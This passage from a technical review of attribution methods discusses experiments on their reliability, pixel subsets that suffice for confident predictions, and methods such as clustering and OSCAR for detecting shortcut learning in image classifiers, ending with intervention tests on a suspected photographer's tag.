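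Experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all cases, both at predicting the direction of the effect and at identifying the features with the largest effects. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. The image tests changed single pixels, which rarely matter much, so the results may not apply to larger regions.

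Some inferences remain possible. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, and all of these methods recover the behaviour of a linear model. For other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. If the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, trying n random values within a range of width δ detects an effect of size ε with probability at least

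1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five values give a 92% chance of detection. The number of model evaluations needed rises steeply when several features change together. For ten features, it is estimated at about 20,000 for a detection rate above 90%. A selected set can help in choosing which features to test first.

### Tiny sets that are enough for a confident prediction

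In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found selected sets that seem to make no sense. They repeatedly masked the pixels whose loss reduced the network's confidence least. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough, on average, for 99% confidence in the same class. These pixels looked like scattered dots, and people who saw only the top 5% of pixels named the right class 19% of the time.

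A ResNet18 network was 95.2% accurate on complete images and 94.8% accurate on the selected 5% of pixels. On a random 5% of pixels, its accuracy was 10%, the chance level for ten classes.

Carter and colleagues interpret the dots as real statistical patterns in the dataset that people cannot see. To test this, they trained new networks using only the selected 5% of each training image. These networks classified test images from their selected pixels with 95.0% accuracy, compared with 51% for networks trained and tested on random pixels.

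Alternatively, the search may exploit one network's overconfidence on unfamiliar, mostly blank images. A second ResNet18, trained on the same complete images from different random initial weights, classified the first network's subsets with only 25.8% accuracy, which supports this reading.

The retraining experiment is inconclusive because the pixels in the test images were also selected using the first network. They were selected to support that network's predictions, so the selection itself may have revealed those predictions to the new networks, which would explain why their accuracy was almost the same as the first network's. A useful control would select pixels that support a randomly assigned class. If new networks could predict that class too, the selection would be leaking information.

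Under either reading, the experiment shows only that the pixels are sufficient. The network may rely on other evidence when given the whole image. Counting the selected pixels over many images was also misleading. One network's subsets were concentrated along the bottom edge, but Carter and colleagues traced this to how their algorithm broke ties.

### Finding shortcuts

Attribution maps are most useful for finding shortcuts, because this takes less information than explaining how a model reasons. If a network that identifies horses relies on a photographer's tag in the corner of the image, a map that highlights the tag is enough to raise suspicion, even if nobody knows how the network combines the tag with other evidence.

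A shortcut that affects few images can miss the threshold for a consensus set, like any feature that matters only in a subgroup. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues addressed this problem in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* by clustering attribution maps. Clustering groups maps with similar highlights, so a small set of maps that highlight the same corner stands out. According to Carter and colleagues, the shortcuts found included source tags and artificial padding around images. No one has to name the shortcut in advance, but a person must still recognise what each group has in common.

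That is difficult when people cannot see the cue. A network can often tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for instance, while clinicians generally cannot. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed a method called OSCAR for such cases. It compares three models:

- the **test model**, which may have learned a shortcut;
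- a **baseline model**, trained for the same task on data in which the label and the suspected attribute are not linked, or as nearly so as possible;
- an **attribute model**, trained to predict the attribute, such as sex.

OSCAR divides each attribution map into regions, ranks the regions by their average score, and takes each region's median rank over all test images. It then measures how closely the test model's ranking agrees with the attribute model's, after removing what the baseline ranking explains. With r for the ordinary correlation between two rankings, this partial correlation is

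(r_test,attribute − r_test,baseline × r_attribute,baseline) / √[(1 − r²_test,baseline)(1 − r²_attribute,baseline)]

If the three correlations are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, in the order in which they first appear, the result is 0.76.

Achara and colleagues trained test models on data in which the label was very strongly linked to sex. For example, only 50 of the 10,000 face photographs showed a blond man or a woman who was not blond. The partial correlations were 0.85–0.97 for hair colour, 0.76–0.92 for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. As the team added counterexamples to the training data, the correlation for X-rays fell towards zero and the correlation for hair colour became negative.

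The baseline model is essential to this comparison because, for X-rays, the ordinary correlation between the test and attribute models barely changed as the shortcut weakened. Testing whether a simple classifier could predict sex from a model's internal activity could not replace the comparison either. For the face models, the classifier did almost as well after balanced training (AUROC 0.97) as after skewed training (0.98). A model can therefore contain information without relying on it for its predictions.

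OSCAR's p-values are probably too small. They come from shuffling the regions as if they were independent, but the maps were made with Grad-CAM, whose coarse grid gives neighbouring regions similar scores. The correlations are still large. OSCAR also requires a suspected attribute, labels for it, and aligned images.

### Why a suspected shortcut needs an intervention

Achara and colleagues describe their correlations as evidence of alignment but not as proof of a shortcut. Two models may highlight the same region for different reasons. Clark and colleagues also showed, in their watermark experiment, that a visually striking region can score highly whether or not it is informative.

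The team therefore also weakened the suspected regions and strengthened the task-related ones inside the network. They measured accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and sex. For one face model, this rose from 21% to 75%, but stayed at 21% on average with misplaced masks. For a second face model, it rose from 17% to 38%, compared with 27% for misplaced masks. One X-ray model improved slightly and the other got slightly worse. These results are stronger evidence than the correlations, at least for faces. However, the intervention altered the network's internal activity, so it does not show how the original network responds to a changed image.

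A direct test changes the suspected cue in the image and leaves everything else alone. For the photographer's tag, this means erasing it from some horse photographs and pasting it onto photographs without horses. A meaningless patch of the same size can serve as the control. The output for "horse" might then be:

| | With tag | Without tag |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| No horse | 0.85 | 0.05 |

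In this hypothetical case, either the horse or the tag is enough to make the output high, so the network behaves much like OR. If the output were high only when both were present, the network would behave like AND. An attribution map could highlight the horse and the tag in both cases.

The researcher should also count how often the tag appears with each class in the training data. If it is equally common in all classes, the tag alone cannot predict the label, and the network may be using it as a suppressor.

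Some cues are too diffuse to erase from an image. For example, signs of a patient's sex may be spread across a whole chest X-ray. Researchers can instead generate a version of the X-ray with those signs altered, but they must then check that the signs of disease have stayed the same.
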